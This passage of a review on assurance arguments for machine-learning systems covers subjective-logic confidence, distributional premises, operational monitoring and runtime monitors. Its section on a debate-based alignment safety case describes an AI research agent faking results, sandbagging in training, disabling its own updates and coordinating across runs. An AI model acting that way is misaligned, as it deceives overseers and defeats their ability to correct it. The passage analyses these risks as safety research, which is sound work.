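The 2024 paper starts from the original contract formula, which lacks the distribution, rather than the improved one. Any distributional premise therefore has to enter through the assumptions.

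### Opinions instead of probabilities

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Subjective logic, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, introduced, separates the two. An opinion about a statement has four parts:

- belief b, the weight in favour of the statement
- disbelief d, the weight against it
- uncertainty u, the weight not committed either way
- base rate a, the probability the statement would have without any evidence.

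The first three add up to 1. To obtain an ordinary probability, the analyst divides the uncertainty according to the base rate:

P = b + a × u

*Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) gives an example with belief 0.4, disbelief 0.2, uncertainty 0.4 and base rate 0.9, which results in a probability of 0.76. Almost half of that figure comes from the base rate rather than from evidence.

Analysts can form opinions from counts. With r observations in favour and s against, the usual formulas are

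b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A detector that finds 9 of 10 pedestrians has the same 90% recall as one that finds 900 of 1,000, but its uncertainty is 0.17 rather than 0.002 because the second detector's opinion is based on much more evidence. Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a probability curve from which analysts can read a lower confidence bound.

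The conditional deduction operator is the counterpart of the formula for P(G). It combines an opinion about A with opinions about G if A is true and if A is false, and produces an opinion about G. The resulting probability agrees with the ordinary formula if the analyst uses the same base rates throughout. The spread of the resulting curve is only an approximation, so a lower bound from it needs some caution.

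### The traffic-sign example

The example is a function that recognises construction signs for a highway pilot. When a construction site is ahead, the pilot should switch off and return control to the driver, so a missed sign is dangerous. Herd and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on GTSRB, a public collection of German traffic-sign images. In their test it recognised 500 construction signs and missed 10, a recall of 98%.

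They formed the following opinions:

| Statement | Basis | b | d | u | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: each construction sign image is classified correctly | 510 test images | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 97.9% |
| Resilience: measures in operation detect failed assumptions and switch the function off | No information | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Assumption: the camera works within its range, with normal noise and the specified weather | Expert judgement | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 91.1% |
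| Top goal: the function satisfies its safety requirements | Deduction from the other three | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 98% |

The belief in the top goal is easy to reproduce. Belief in the assumption counts towards the sufficiency claim, disbelief counts towards the resilience claim, and uncertainty is split between them by the assumption's base rate of 0.5:

0.874 × 0.977 + 0.051 × 0 + 0.075 × (0.5 × 0.977 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.89

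In the same breakdown, the size of the test accounts for less than 0.004 of the remaining uncertainty of 0.092. The rest comes from the lack of evidence about resilience, so finding out what the function does with a faulty camera would help far more than testing another thousand signs. This conclusion would hold even if the expert's numbers changed by a fair amount.

The expected probability of 98% is harder to accept. With the probabilities in the table, the ordinary formula gives

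0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.936

The published figure is correct only if the top goal has a base rate of about 0.98. That amounts to presuming, without evidence in the paper, that the function almost always succeeds when its assumptions fail. With a base rate of 0.5, the lower bound also falls, from the published 89.6% to about 80%. The 98% happens to equal the measured recall, so a reader looking only at that column would conclude that doubt about the camera and the weather made no difference.

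A second difficulty is that the two percentages measure different things. The sufficiency claim covers every construction sign image, and ten misses refute it. The 97.9% is instead the chance of recognising the next sign. To match it, the 91.1% should be the share of signs that the car passes with a working camera in the specified weather, but the expert judged the assumption "very likely true with high confidence". Although nobody made any observations, the formulas for counts give this judgement the weight of about 25, nearly all favourable.

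The assumption also leaves out the distributional premise, since it requires the weather to be as specified but does not cover how often each kind occurs. As with the pedestrian detector, recall could fall in a region with a different mix of weather, even if every part of the assumption were true. In the diagram, the premise is implicit in the arrow from the test result to the sufficiency claim. Herd and colleagues copy the opinion across that arrow unchanged, which is the same as being certain that the test result applies on the road.

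### Two readings of a context link

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to whole GSN diagrams. It assigns an opinion to each goal, solution and assumption. It assigns two to each solid arrow, one for the claim if its support is sound and one for the claim if it is not. Each pair expresses how far the support justifies the claim, and could come from a confidence argument at an assurance claim point.

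This gives the distributional premise a place on the arrow from the test report to the claim, where the author judges whether the 2% goal is true, given that the report is accurate. For the pedestrian detector, an author who knows the traffic counts should assign close to total disbelief. In the paper's worked example, however, every such arrow has the same preset belief of 0.95 and uncertainty of 0.05. An author who kept those values would strongly support a premise that nobody had examined.

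If the premise is in an assumption node, the paper offers two readings of the hollow arrow that leads to it.

In the conditional reading, the goal and the goals above it stay conditional on the assumption. The detector's goal would read "The detector misses fewer than 2% of pedestrians, if at least eight-ninths of them appear by day". A vehicle team in another city can compare this condition with its own traffic counts. But the number beside the goal doesn't reflect how likely the condition is to hold. A top goal also accumulates the conditions of the goals below it. If it depends on 20 independent assumptions, each with a probability of 95%, the chance that all hold is only 36%.

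The unconditional reading applies the deduction operator and produces one opinion about the goal. In the illustration at the start of this section, doubt about the premise lowers the number beside the goal from 0.95 to 0.885, but the new number doesn't show the reason for the doubt. A goal at 0.885 might rest on a good detector and a doubtful premise, or on a mediocre detector and a secure premise, and the two cases need quite different remedies. The paper's diagrams reduce this problem by keeping the conditional goal and its opinion next to the combined one.

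The combined opinion can also be wrong when several goals share an assumption. Herd and colleagues mark an assumption as "consumed" once they have combined it with a goal, so that nobody applies it again further up. This does not help if two goals side by side each consume a copy. Suppose a car has a camera and a laser scanner, either of which is enough to avoid a collision, and the illustration's figures apply to both. If the analyst treats the two combined opinions as independent, the probability that both fail is

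0.115 × 0.115 = 1.3%

If both depend on the same premise about traffic, and are otherwise independent, the correct figure is

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 5.1%

The unconditional reading would then understate the risk by a factor of almost four. The safe procedure is to keep both goals conditional until they meet in the argument, and to combine the assumption with them only at that point. In the 2026 paper, Herd and colleagues acknowledge that pieces of evidence often depend on each other, for instance when several metrics come from one dataset, but they leave the problem for later.

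The paper is more cautious than its predecessor about failed assumptions. Where data are sparse, it recommends an opinion with high disbelief. Applying this to the traffic-sign example, with total disbelief in resilience, would give the top goal about 89% instead of 98%. The main results of the worked example do not show this effect, because the conditional and unconditional opinions about its top goal are identical, as they would be if the assumption were certain. A separate graph shows that confidence falls as the opinion about the assumption becomes less favorable.

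A premise in a context node gets no number under either reading. The method gives opinions only to elements that can be true or false, and the paper works out the context link only for assumptions. A context node containing "Representative test set T" would therefore have no effect on the result.

### The NASA review

In their NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve earlier methods. They tried to reproduce each method's published example and then changed it slightly to see whether the result remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example too unclear to modify.

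One counterexample has 21 hazards and strong evidence that the measure against one of them does not work. The method still rates the safety claim as 76.5% sufficient. When Graydon and Holloway relabel 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about its behaviour, the figure falls to 7.9%.

Another counterexample concerns a method by Duan and colleagues that already used subjective logic. It starts from an argument about an airport X-ray machine, in which a formal proof supports the software with 95% belief and a failed test contradicts it with 95% disbelief. The combined opinion is 49% belief and 49% disbelief, but belief in the safety of the whole machine is 90%. In practice, engineers would investigate the failed test first. The argument also places the completeness of the hazard analysis in a context node, so doubts about it don't affect the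 result.

The review's more basic objection is the lack of validation. Most of the proposals offer one worked example with a plausible answer, which cannot show that the method works in general. Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers analysts must supply. In one of the few experiments they found, 31 students assessed short arguments. When the same student judged the same argument twice, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 step on a five-point scale. Graydon and Holloway ask for evidence that different analysts reach similar results, that harmless differences in how they write the argument do not affect those results, and that low confidence goes with more accidents.

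The newer papers answer some of the technical criticisms. Graydon and Holloway object to rating evidence in isolation, since a test can support one claim well and another badly. The 2026 paper deals with this directly by putting opinions on the arrows. It also requires authors to decide whether a goal needs all of its supporting goals or just one. If the X-ray machine needs both its software and its safety interlock, belief in its safety cannot exceed the 49% for the software.

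Another weakness is that the 2026 paper merges independent evidence with the same operator that Duan and colleagues used. Suppose an expert's opinion about the traffic mix has the same values as the one about the camera, and a traffic count contradicts it with 95% disbelief and 5% uncertainty. Merging the two still gives the premise a probability of about 38%. A reviewer would have good reason to discard the expert's opinion instead.

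The probability of a premise also depends on how the author words the assumptions. One author writes "Operating conditions match the test" and rates it at 90%. Another, describing the same car in the same city, writes separate assumptions about time of day, weather and type of street, rates each at 90%, and treats them as independent. The second author's premise has a probability of 73%.

Neither paper provides the validation demanded. The 2024 example has one measured opinion, one expert opinion and one left blank, and the 2026 example uses only illustrative opinions. Neither paper reports comparing results between analysts or against accident records. The 2024 paper cites Graydon and Holloway's work and acknowledges that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes.

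*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes a more favourable view of quantification, arguing that a probability for the top claim would help developers see which doubts matter most and decide when they have done enough work. Even rough numbers are reasonable for comparing doubts, as the traffic-sign example shows. But deciding when to stop work requires numbers that someone has checked, because a small change in an expert's opinion could decide whether the system goes on the road.

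### Where a number for P(A) could come from

The best source depends on what A is about. If A is a condition on single inputs, such as a working camera, vehicle logs can show how often it holds. If A is about the mix of inputs, it is either true or false for a whole city. In the illustration, the system would then meet its requirements in 95% of cases in a city where A is true and in 30% of cases in a city where it is false. The 0.885 would be an average over these two possibilities and not the rate in any city.

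The premise "operational data follow the distribution of the test data" also has to allow some tolerance, because the two distributions almost certainly don't match exactly. The pedestrian detector needs only the weaker premise that more than eight-ninths of pedestrians appear by day, and an analyst can use a traffic count to estimate the probability that this is true. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in a random sample appear by day. If the analyst initially considers every share equally likely, the probability that the true share exceeds eight-ninths is about 86%. With 3,600 of 4,000, it is about 99%.

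The argument needs the belief that the share of pedestrians who appear by day is high enough. An analyst could easily enter the belief that the next pedestrian will appear by day instead, because that is what the formulas for counts give. It is 0.90 for counts of 900 and 100, and almost the same for 3,600 and 400.

A manufacturer with experience in other cities could use its record. If the mix stayed within tolerance after 16 of 20 earlier launches, the formulas give a probability of 77% for the next one. This figure assumes that the next city resembles the earlier ones, which is another distributional assumption. Burton and Herd use the term "uncertainty escalator" for this kind of regress, in which each probability depends on knowledge that is itself uncertain. Operational data can update the probability after release, but *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates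 in safety arguments* lists the representativeness of data among the judgements that teams revisit infrequently.

Expert judgement is the remaining source, and the 2024 example depends on it. That judgement would be more convincing if several experts gave their opinions separately and the team published the spread, along with how often the experts' earlier judgements had proved right.

Even a good value for P(A) does not determine P(G | not A). "Not A" covers every mix with too few daytime pedestrians. If their share is just below eight-ninths, the detector misses slightly more than 2% of pedestrians, and if everyone walks at night, it misses 10%. The team has to say which of these mixes are likely before it can work out how the detector performs when the premise fails.

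In *CUBICS*, Herd and colleagues apply the deduction operator to the conditions themselves, which is simpler. Day and night replace "A" and "not A", each with its own miss rate, and the opinion about the premise becomes an opinion about the share of pedestrians in each. The city's count, with 60% of pedestrians by day, then gives a miss rate of 4.6% without anyone having to decide how strongly to believe that the road matches the test.

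## Operational claim points, automated valet parking and debate: claims about use after release

A traffic count made before release describes the streets at that time. The 2% goal covers the car's whole service life, and the mix of day and night can change during that life. An argument that relies on the count therefore also needs a claim about use after release, and someone responsible for keeping that claim true.

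### Operational claim points

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) propose marking such places in a GSN diagram with an operational claim point (OCP). An OCP leads to an argument about how people will use and maintain the system. It has the same symbol as an assurance claim point (ACP), which leads to reasons for confidence in the design-time argument. Some of the evidence for an OCP may not exist until the system is in service.

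In the insulin pump example from the paper that introduced ACPs, an OCP on the context node defining routine use leads to a separate operational argument that actual use stays "sufficiently close" to the definition throughout the pump's life. In hospitals, the evidence is procedures and audit reports. For patients at home, it is training materials and records of follow-up checks, which take place every 3 months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every 12 months for established patients.

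The context node that lists credible hazards has both an ACP and an OCP. The ACP links to reasons for believing the list was complete at design time, and the OCP links to an argument that the team will identify new hazards if they arise in use.

The two arguments are separate because they have different readers. According to Fenn and colleagues, operators often find the design-time safety case too complicated and replace it with a simple diagram of safety barriers, which doesn't explain how each barrier contributes to safety. With OCPs, operators need to read only the parts they are responsible for, and can still trace each one to the design claim that depends on it. Designers have to state what they expect of operators instead of mentioning "standard operating procedures" in a context or assumption node.

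The pump's operational argument is much better than an unsupported definition of routine use, but its checks are so far apart that an established patient could use the pump in an unexpected way for almost a year before anyone noticed. The argument also has no claim about how common each type of patient is, which a claim about the average failure rate would need.

### An owner for the daytime share

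Suppose that the car with the invented detector goes into service in another city, where a count in June puts the daytime share of pedestrians at 93%. The expected miss rate is 1.63%, so the detector meets its limit. The count supports the goal "At least 90% of pedestrians in operation appear by day", and an OCP on the count leads to an operational argument with these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
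| Claim | Each week, at least 90% of the pedestrians whom the fleet encounters appear by day |
| Owner | The fleet operator's safety manager |
| Measurement | The daytime share of the pedestrians that the cars detect, calculated every Monday |
| Trigger | A share below 91% |
| Response | The cars stop driving at night, which brings the miss rate down to 1% |

The trigger is 91% because a true daytime share of 90% appears as about 91% among the detections.

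An OCP does not itself require a trigger or a response, but without them the claim could become false while the cars carried on as before. The owner also has to be able to act. The fleet operator can stop the cars from driving at night, but the detector's supplier cannot. A second operator with the same cars in a nightlife district would need its own operational argument. Fenn and colleagues leave open how to link several operational arguments to one design and how to find faults that disable several operational measures at once.

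*Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2025) applies OCPs to a published safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A block that absorbs the particle beam has to cool between experiments. In a hypothetical scenario, the operators at first wait for a fixed minimum time. Monitoring then shows that some experiments start before the block is cool enough, perhaps because newer staff don't understand the danger or because the original cooling calculation was wrong. The engineers respond by adding an automatic control that measures the block's temperature and prevents the next experiment from starting until the temperature is low enough.

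Fenn and colleagues conclude that the manual procedure then doesn't need an OCP. That is right for the procedure, but the temperature sensor could drift or fail in service, so it would need its own OCP. The same paper places an OCP on the maintenance of another monitoring system in the accelerator.

### Exposure before evidence

In the collider story, the unsafe starts happen before anyone corrects the procedure, and the car fleet has the same problem. If the fleet encounters 10,000 pedestrians a week and the daytime share falls to 80% just after a Monday calculation, the miss rate rises to 2.8%. The cars then miss about 280 pedestrians before the next calculation, 80 more than the limit allows. With daily calculations, the excess would be about 11.

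Accident records would show the change much more slowly. If one missed pedestrian in 1,000 leads to a collision, the chance of four weeks without a collision is about 52% at the June mix and 33% at the new one. A month without collisions would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had changed. Counting pedestrians by day and night gives a far better early warning, provided the team has identified time of day as a condition that matters.

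Some changes are predictable enough to need no warning. For example, December evenings are dark every year, so the operator can plan to restrict night driving from October. A small initial fleet limits the harm from unpredictable changes. With a tenth of the cars, there would be an excess of about 8 missed pedestrians a week instead of 80, and 1,000 pedestrians a week would still be plenty to distinguish a share of 80% from one of 93%.

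An operational argument can limit how long a false premise lasts, but like AMLAS's log of deployment assumptions, it does not show that the premise is true at release. Without the June count, the missing evidence would have to come from the first cars on the road.

### Monitoring without true labels

The Monday calculation includes only the pedestrians whom the cars detect, so a detector that gets worse at night makes the traffic mix look safer. Suppose that the true daytime share is 85%, and that street lamps fail in several districts and the detector starts to miss half of all pedestrians at night. The daytime share among the detections is then 91.8%, which is above the trigger, so it does not set off the response even though the overall miss rate is 8.35%. With the lamps working, the same traffic would give 86.2% and set off the response.

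The operator can avoid this error with roadside counters, or by having people label a random sample of all recorded images. But the car needs to react before people can label the images. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) train a second network to estimate, from the image alone, how well the first is likely to perform.

They added five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 images of speed signs, which gave 25 versions of the dataset, and measured a sign classifier's accuracy on each. Each level of accuracy has a response:

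- Above 70%, the car drives normally.
- Between 40% and 70%, it limits its speed.
- Below 40%, it stops or hands over to a person.

The monitor classified 92% of its test images correctly. A monitor that always output "normal" would score 60%, because 15 of the 25 versions belong in that category. The test was also fairly easy, since the same sign could appear in both the training and the test data with different amounts of haze or blur.

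A safety argument needs to link thresholds to responses, and it also needs to support the thresholds themselves. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a distribution shift may leave a system safe but still invalidate the calibration behind a runtime threshold. A monitor trained on artificial haze could misjudge real fog, so the 92% figure also depends on a distributional assumption.

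### Automated valet parking

In automated valet parking, the driver leaves the car in a drop-off zone and the car drives itself to a free space. It must not collide with a pedestrian while moving. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) presents a GSN pattern for such a system that uses only goals, strategies and the arrows between them, with no context or assumption nodes. The ODD is an input file for the tools that produce the evidence, so the diagram contains no statement about operating conditions that a reviewer could question.

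Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, bring operating conditions into this argument. They attach confidence models to three solutions that support the claim about the object detector:

| Solution | Subject | Measurement | Link to operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sn8.1 | Data | Share of the dataset that shows relevant scenarios | A rating of the ODD |
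| Sn9.1 | Robustness of the model | Variation in the output when parts of the network are switched off at random | The same rating, together with the completeness of the data |
| Sn11.1 | Testing | Difference between the outputs and the correct answers | The result for robustness |

The conditions come from a causal risk analysis. It starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian behind an obstacle, and traces the events that could lead to it and those that could follow. For each event, the analysts list the conditions that matter, including rain, fog, lighting, sun angle and speed, and divide each into measurable ranges. For example, the range for the thickest fog is visibility below 60 metres.

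They then convert the resulting fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every state of the variables it depends on. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. While the car drives, sensor readings set the values of some variables, and the network recalculates the confidence in each solution for the conditions the sensors report, rather than for average conditions.

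Like the figures from the uncertainty wrappers described earlier, these estimates stay valid when the mix of conditions changes, but only while the readings are reliable. In an invented example, a detector fails 40% of the time in thick fog, which is present 5% of the time, and 1% of the time otherwise. The fog sensor misses a fifth of the fog but never reports fog in clear air. After a "no fog" reading, the failure probability is about 1.4%. In a region with fog 20% of the time, the same reading leaves a failure probability of about 2.9%. A network that still had the 5% figure in its table would understate the risk there by about half.

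The measure for the data is also weak because it only divides the number of relevant scenes in a dataset by the total number of samples. If the relevant scenes are pedestrians by day and by night, the invented test set scores 100%, and so would a set with no night-time images. The experts' tables would have to compensate for this weakness.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulated drives to refine the boundaries of the ODD, and their published example shows why people should check the result. One rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h under certain light and visibility conditions. Another rule permits speeds above about 57 km/h under the same conditions if rainfall is below 1.84 cm per hour. The two rules therefore contradict each other for a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain under those conditions.

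The evaluation consists of a software prototype and a demonstration in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the confidence score is recalculated as the weather changes. This shows that the calculation can run during a drive. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance don't report comparing the scores with the detector's actual success rate, so it is unknown whether a score of 0.9 means the detector is right nine times out of ten. A natural first test would be to group simulated scenes by score and count the detector's errors in each group.

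### Finding the claims that a change affects

When a premise fails, the safety team has to find every claim that depends on it. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the GSN standard into a form that software can search, with 58 logical rules. Under one rule, if an assumption is not valid, any element with that assumption as its context is not valid either. If the fleet operator's software marks the assumption about the daytime share as invalid, the 2% goal attached to it loses its valid status. A valid assumption is not enough to establish a goal, which also needs evidence.

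The rule can be too strict. If the daytime share falls from 90% to 89%, the statement "At least 90% of pedestrians appear by day" becomes false, but the detector still meets its limit with a miss rate of 1.99%. The change of status is therefore best treated as a prompt for review. Momcilovic and colleagues also acknowledge that the software does not check what the statements mean, so a person or a monitor has to report that an assumption has failed. A premise that is only implied by the arrow between the test report and the goal cannot be marked, because the argument contains no statement of it.

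Sorokin and colleagues instead use a tool that traces changes through the input files. When the requirements change, the tool repeats the work for every goal that uses them directly, and for other goals only if the new results differ from the old. The ODD is an input to the goals about perception and system tests, but not to those about route planning and steering, so a new ODD file would lead to new perception tests. But if the daytime share fell from 93% to 80%, the file would stay the same and the tool would not repeat any work.

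The team can prevent this by making the expected share a separate input. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes machine-readable labels for GSN elements that show which claims still need evidence and which assumptions are being actively monitored. A reviewer could also use such labels to list the assumptions that nobody is monitoring.

### Continued honesty as a claim

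Developers of language models also have to argue that good behaviour in training will last. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They mainly consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

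Training is a debate in which one player breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how probable each claim is. A model that imitates human judges decides the outcome, which determines the players' rewards. The rules are meant to make honesty the best strategy, where "honesty" means giving correct answers.

The sketch uses Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), the notation of the reliability templates described earlier, rather than GSN. It has four main claims:

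1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not rise above a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The third claim serves as the distributional premise. Stating the premise as a claim is a strength, because a claim needs evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that safety cases for advanced AI models concentrate too much on the release decision and neglect the rest of the system's life.

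Continued training supports the third claim. Every answer and action during deployment goes through a debate, and the developers update the agent every k steps with the same reward rule as before. The questions in deployment therefore need not match those in training, as long as the updates correct the agent quickly enough. The evidence has to show that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model.

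The sketch also deals with the timing problem, by requiring a low-stakes setting. If ρ is the most harm that a single decision can do, then ρk is roughly the most that can go wrong before the next update, and it must be small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an honest agent, grows no faster than

ρk√T

If the trained agent still makes mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound has a second term:

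ρk√T + ρε′T

When the number of decisions quadruples, the first term doubles and the second quadruples. Continued training therefore keeps reducing the average loss per decision from adapting to new conditions, but the total loss from the remaining mistakes grows in proportion to use.

A pedestrian detector could not meet the low-stakes condition, because a single miss can kill someone. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third claim fails in high-stakes settings, where developers cannot wait for an update to correct a mistake.

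### What continued training leaves open

Debate also provides a substitute for the true labels that are missing in operation, but the quality of that substitute depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues assume that the judges reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". This is another distributional premise, and continued training cannot fix the problem if it is false.

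In an invented example, the judges reward a wrong answer to 1% of routine questions and 20% of unusual ones, and the agent learns to give whatever answer they reward. If 5% of questions are unusual, the agent is wrong 1.95% of the time. If that share rises to 30% in deployment, the error rate rises to 6.7%, and every further update reinforces the same wrong answers. The sketch restricts the agent to questions about AI research, where its designers expect less systematic bias, but the third claim would be stronger with a supporting claim about the mix of questions.

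The fourth claim depends on how errors cluster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, with an average error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. If the agent instead makes no errors in 99 runs out of 100 and gets 10% of its actions wrong in the remaining run, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance is 1 in 100. Buhl and colleagues propose a probability distribution for the error rate instead of a single value. That distribution has to describe how the rate varies between runs. They also require that separate runs can't coordinate, which is why the developers reset the data centre.

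Several other assumptions remain:

- The agent does not hold back good strategies during training to stop the developers from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to establish this and call it a major gap.
- Small changes in the probabilities assigned to claims do not change the outcome of a debate. The sketch leaves the evidence for this blank.
- The developers follow the deployment procedure, and the agent does not interfere with it, for example by disabling the updates.

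Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available.

Continued training can also undermine the fourth claim while it supports the third. It may make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent might need only three bad actions for sabotage instead of ten. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines an argument that a model is unable to pursue hidden goals, recommends that safety cases define triggers for reassessment, including sudden gains in capability. For the debate sketch, a suitable trigger would be a drop in the number of bad actions the agent needs to get a false paper past the checks, tested after each round of updates.

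## What the arguments share, and what studies of practice show

The published arguments concern very different systems, but many leave the same part of the distributional premise unsupported, namely how often each permitted condition occurs in use. The table compares the arguments. Few of the publications name an owner for the premise, so the responsibility column lists whoever would have to supply or maintain the evidence.

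| Argument | Place of the premise | Shifts covered | Evidence | Responsible | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch pedestrian detectors | Assumption nodes, later also data goals and claim points | Covariate and label | Vehicle tests and monitoring, only proposed | System team for the road, component team for the test data | The two teams' figures agree |
| Chassis control | Goals about the domain and robustness | Covariate, as unexpected conditions | Field data compared with the domain model | Component engineers | How often each road condition occurs |
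| Retinal diagnosis | Context nodes, or nowhere | Covariate, for two types of scanner | Tests on both types | Nobody named | Disease prevalence and referral rules |
| AMLAS | Context node, data goals, log of deployment assumptions | Covariate, mainly as coverage | Data validation results | Component team, with the system team for the requirements | Frequencies in operation |
| SMIRK | As in AMLAS | All three, but only in the simulator | Identical simulator settings | Developers | Real roads resemble the simulator |
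| Cell-based reliability | Goal about the operational profile | Covariate and label | Sample of operational inputs | Reliability analysts | Future use, correct cell labels |
| Reshaped test set | Calculation of the error rate | Covariate and label, if the neurons respond to them | Activation histograms from operation | Test team and operator | Unchanged labels, no missing conditions |
| Fraunhofer's numerical bound | Three separate claims | All three, in part | Statistical tests, repeated labelling, expert estimates | Testers and domain experts | Correct proportions inside the scope |
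| Traffic signs with subjective logic | Assumption node with a degree of belief | Covariate, as departures from the specified conditions | Expert judgement | The expert | Frequencies of the permitted conditions |
| Operational claim points | Separate operational argument | Whichever changes in use the author names | Audits, training records, follow-up checks | Operator | No harmful change between checks |
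| Valet parking | Input file, later also confidence models | Covariate, for measured conditions | Sensor readings and expert probability tables | Experts who fill in the tables | Accurate readings and tables |
| AI debate | One of the four main claims | Changes in the questions | Continued training | AI developer | Judges reward correct answers |

Concept shift gets the least attention. Only the Fraunhofer bound explicitly allows for a change in the correct label, such as a redesigned stop sign, and it does so through an expert's estimate of use outside the scope.

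### Stating the premise, supporting it and limiting the harm

Suppose that cars with the invented detector encounter 10,000 pedestrians a week, 60% of them by day. They miss 460 pedestrians a week, although the 2% limit allows only 200. An assumption node stating that 90% of pedestrians appear by day does not reduce the number missed. Unless a reader who knows the traffic objects, the cars will have missed 13,520 more pedestrians than the limit allows after a year. Supporting evidence, such as a traffic count, would have shown before release that the assumption was false. A weekly check with a rule that stops night driving would have limited the excess to about 260.

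Stating the premise takes the least work of these measures, and the other two usually depend on it, because a team can't count or monitor a condition it hasn't identified. Evidence goes out of date, and monitoring reacts only after some harm, so a team usually needs both. All three measures matter less if the detector stays within its limit both by day and at night.

### How machine-learning practitioners handle assumptions

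The data scientists and engineers who build a component are often the first people who could notice the premise. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed, for about an hour each, 22 machine-learning practitioners chosen from 52 people who answered an open call. Thirteen were engineers or data scientists and five were managers. The others included designers, ethicists and academics. The participants described how they identify and handle assumptions, then analysed extracts from the documentation of three language models.

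Most of the practitioners studied looked for assumptions only when something went wrong or looked odd. One technical lead's team took parts of its data for granted and looked for errors only after a model performed surprisingly well. Before release, nothing similar prompts a team to question its distributional premise about the traffic, because a miss rate of 1.9% against a limit of 2% is the result it hoped for.

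Participants also recorded assumptions informally, for example in change logs or as short statements without reasons. One admitted forgetting the thinking behind such notes. A couple mentioned dedicated assumption trackers, but these are apparently used mainly for brief descriptions.

Mothilal and colleagues recommend writing each assumption together with the conclusion it supports. "The test set is representative" would become "The test set has the same mix of day and night as the road, so the miss rate measured on it applies there." GSN already encourages part of this, because authors have to attach an assumption node to a particular goal or strategy.

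The study is not about safety cases, and its interviews produced themes rather than frequencies, so it cannot show how many GSN arguments omit the premise. The researchers also acknowledge that direct questions can miss assumptions people do not know they are making. Still, the findings give safety engineers good reason not to expect a machine-learning team's documentation to contain the premise.

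### Assumptions behind formal guarantees

Researchers who prove that a system is safe have a stronger incentive to state their assumptions, because the proof depends on them. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts with physical equipment. The papers date from 2014 to 2024 and cover control, verification and safety measures during operation. The researchers extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from them.

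In slightly simplified notation, an analysis establishes an abstract guarantee Ĝ for a model m and its design-time data x. An assumption A connects this guarantee to the real system w in its environment e:

Ĝ(m, x) and A(w, e, m, x) ⇒ G(w, e)

One of the survey's examples of A is the distributional premise, "no distribution shift", which means that observations in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. For the invented detector, Ĝ is the test-set result, G is the claim about the road, and A is the statement missing from the simplest version of the diagram.

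Li and colleagues labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, applying 637 tags in total. Half of those 637 concern how a paper represents its system mathematically or whether that model is valid. Sensing and perception together account for 8.5%, and the two tags for neural networks account for only about 4%.

These percentages are shares of all tags, not of papers that use neural networks, so they do not show how often a guarantee about a network lacks the assumptions it needs. Li and colleagues also warn that their broad tag for mathematical representation may include assumptions that belonged under other tags. The survey records whether authors state an assumption, not whether they have evidence for it, and page limits may explain some omissions. A safety team that cites a published proof in a solution node should therefore check what the proof assumes about perception and data,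 even if the paper does not list those assumptions.

### How practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) is the study closest to GSN practice. Its 19 interviewees, recruited through the researchers' professional networks, had all worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems. They averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, and 17 had used GSN or another structured notation. Two analysts coded the transcripts separately and then discussed their differences.

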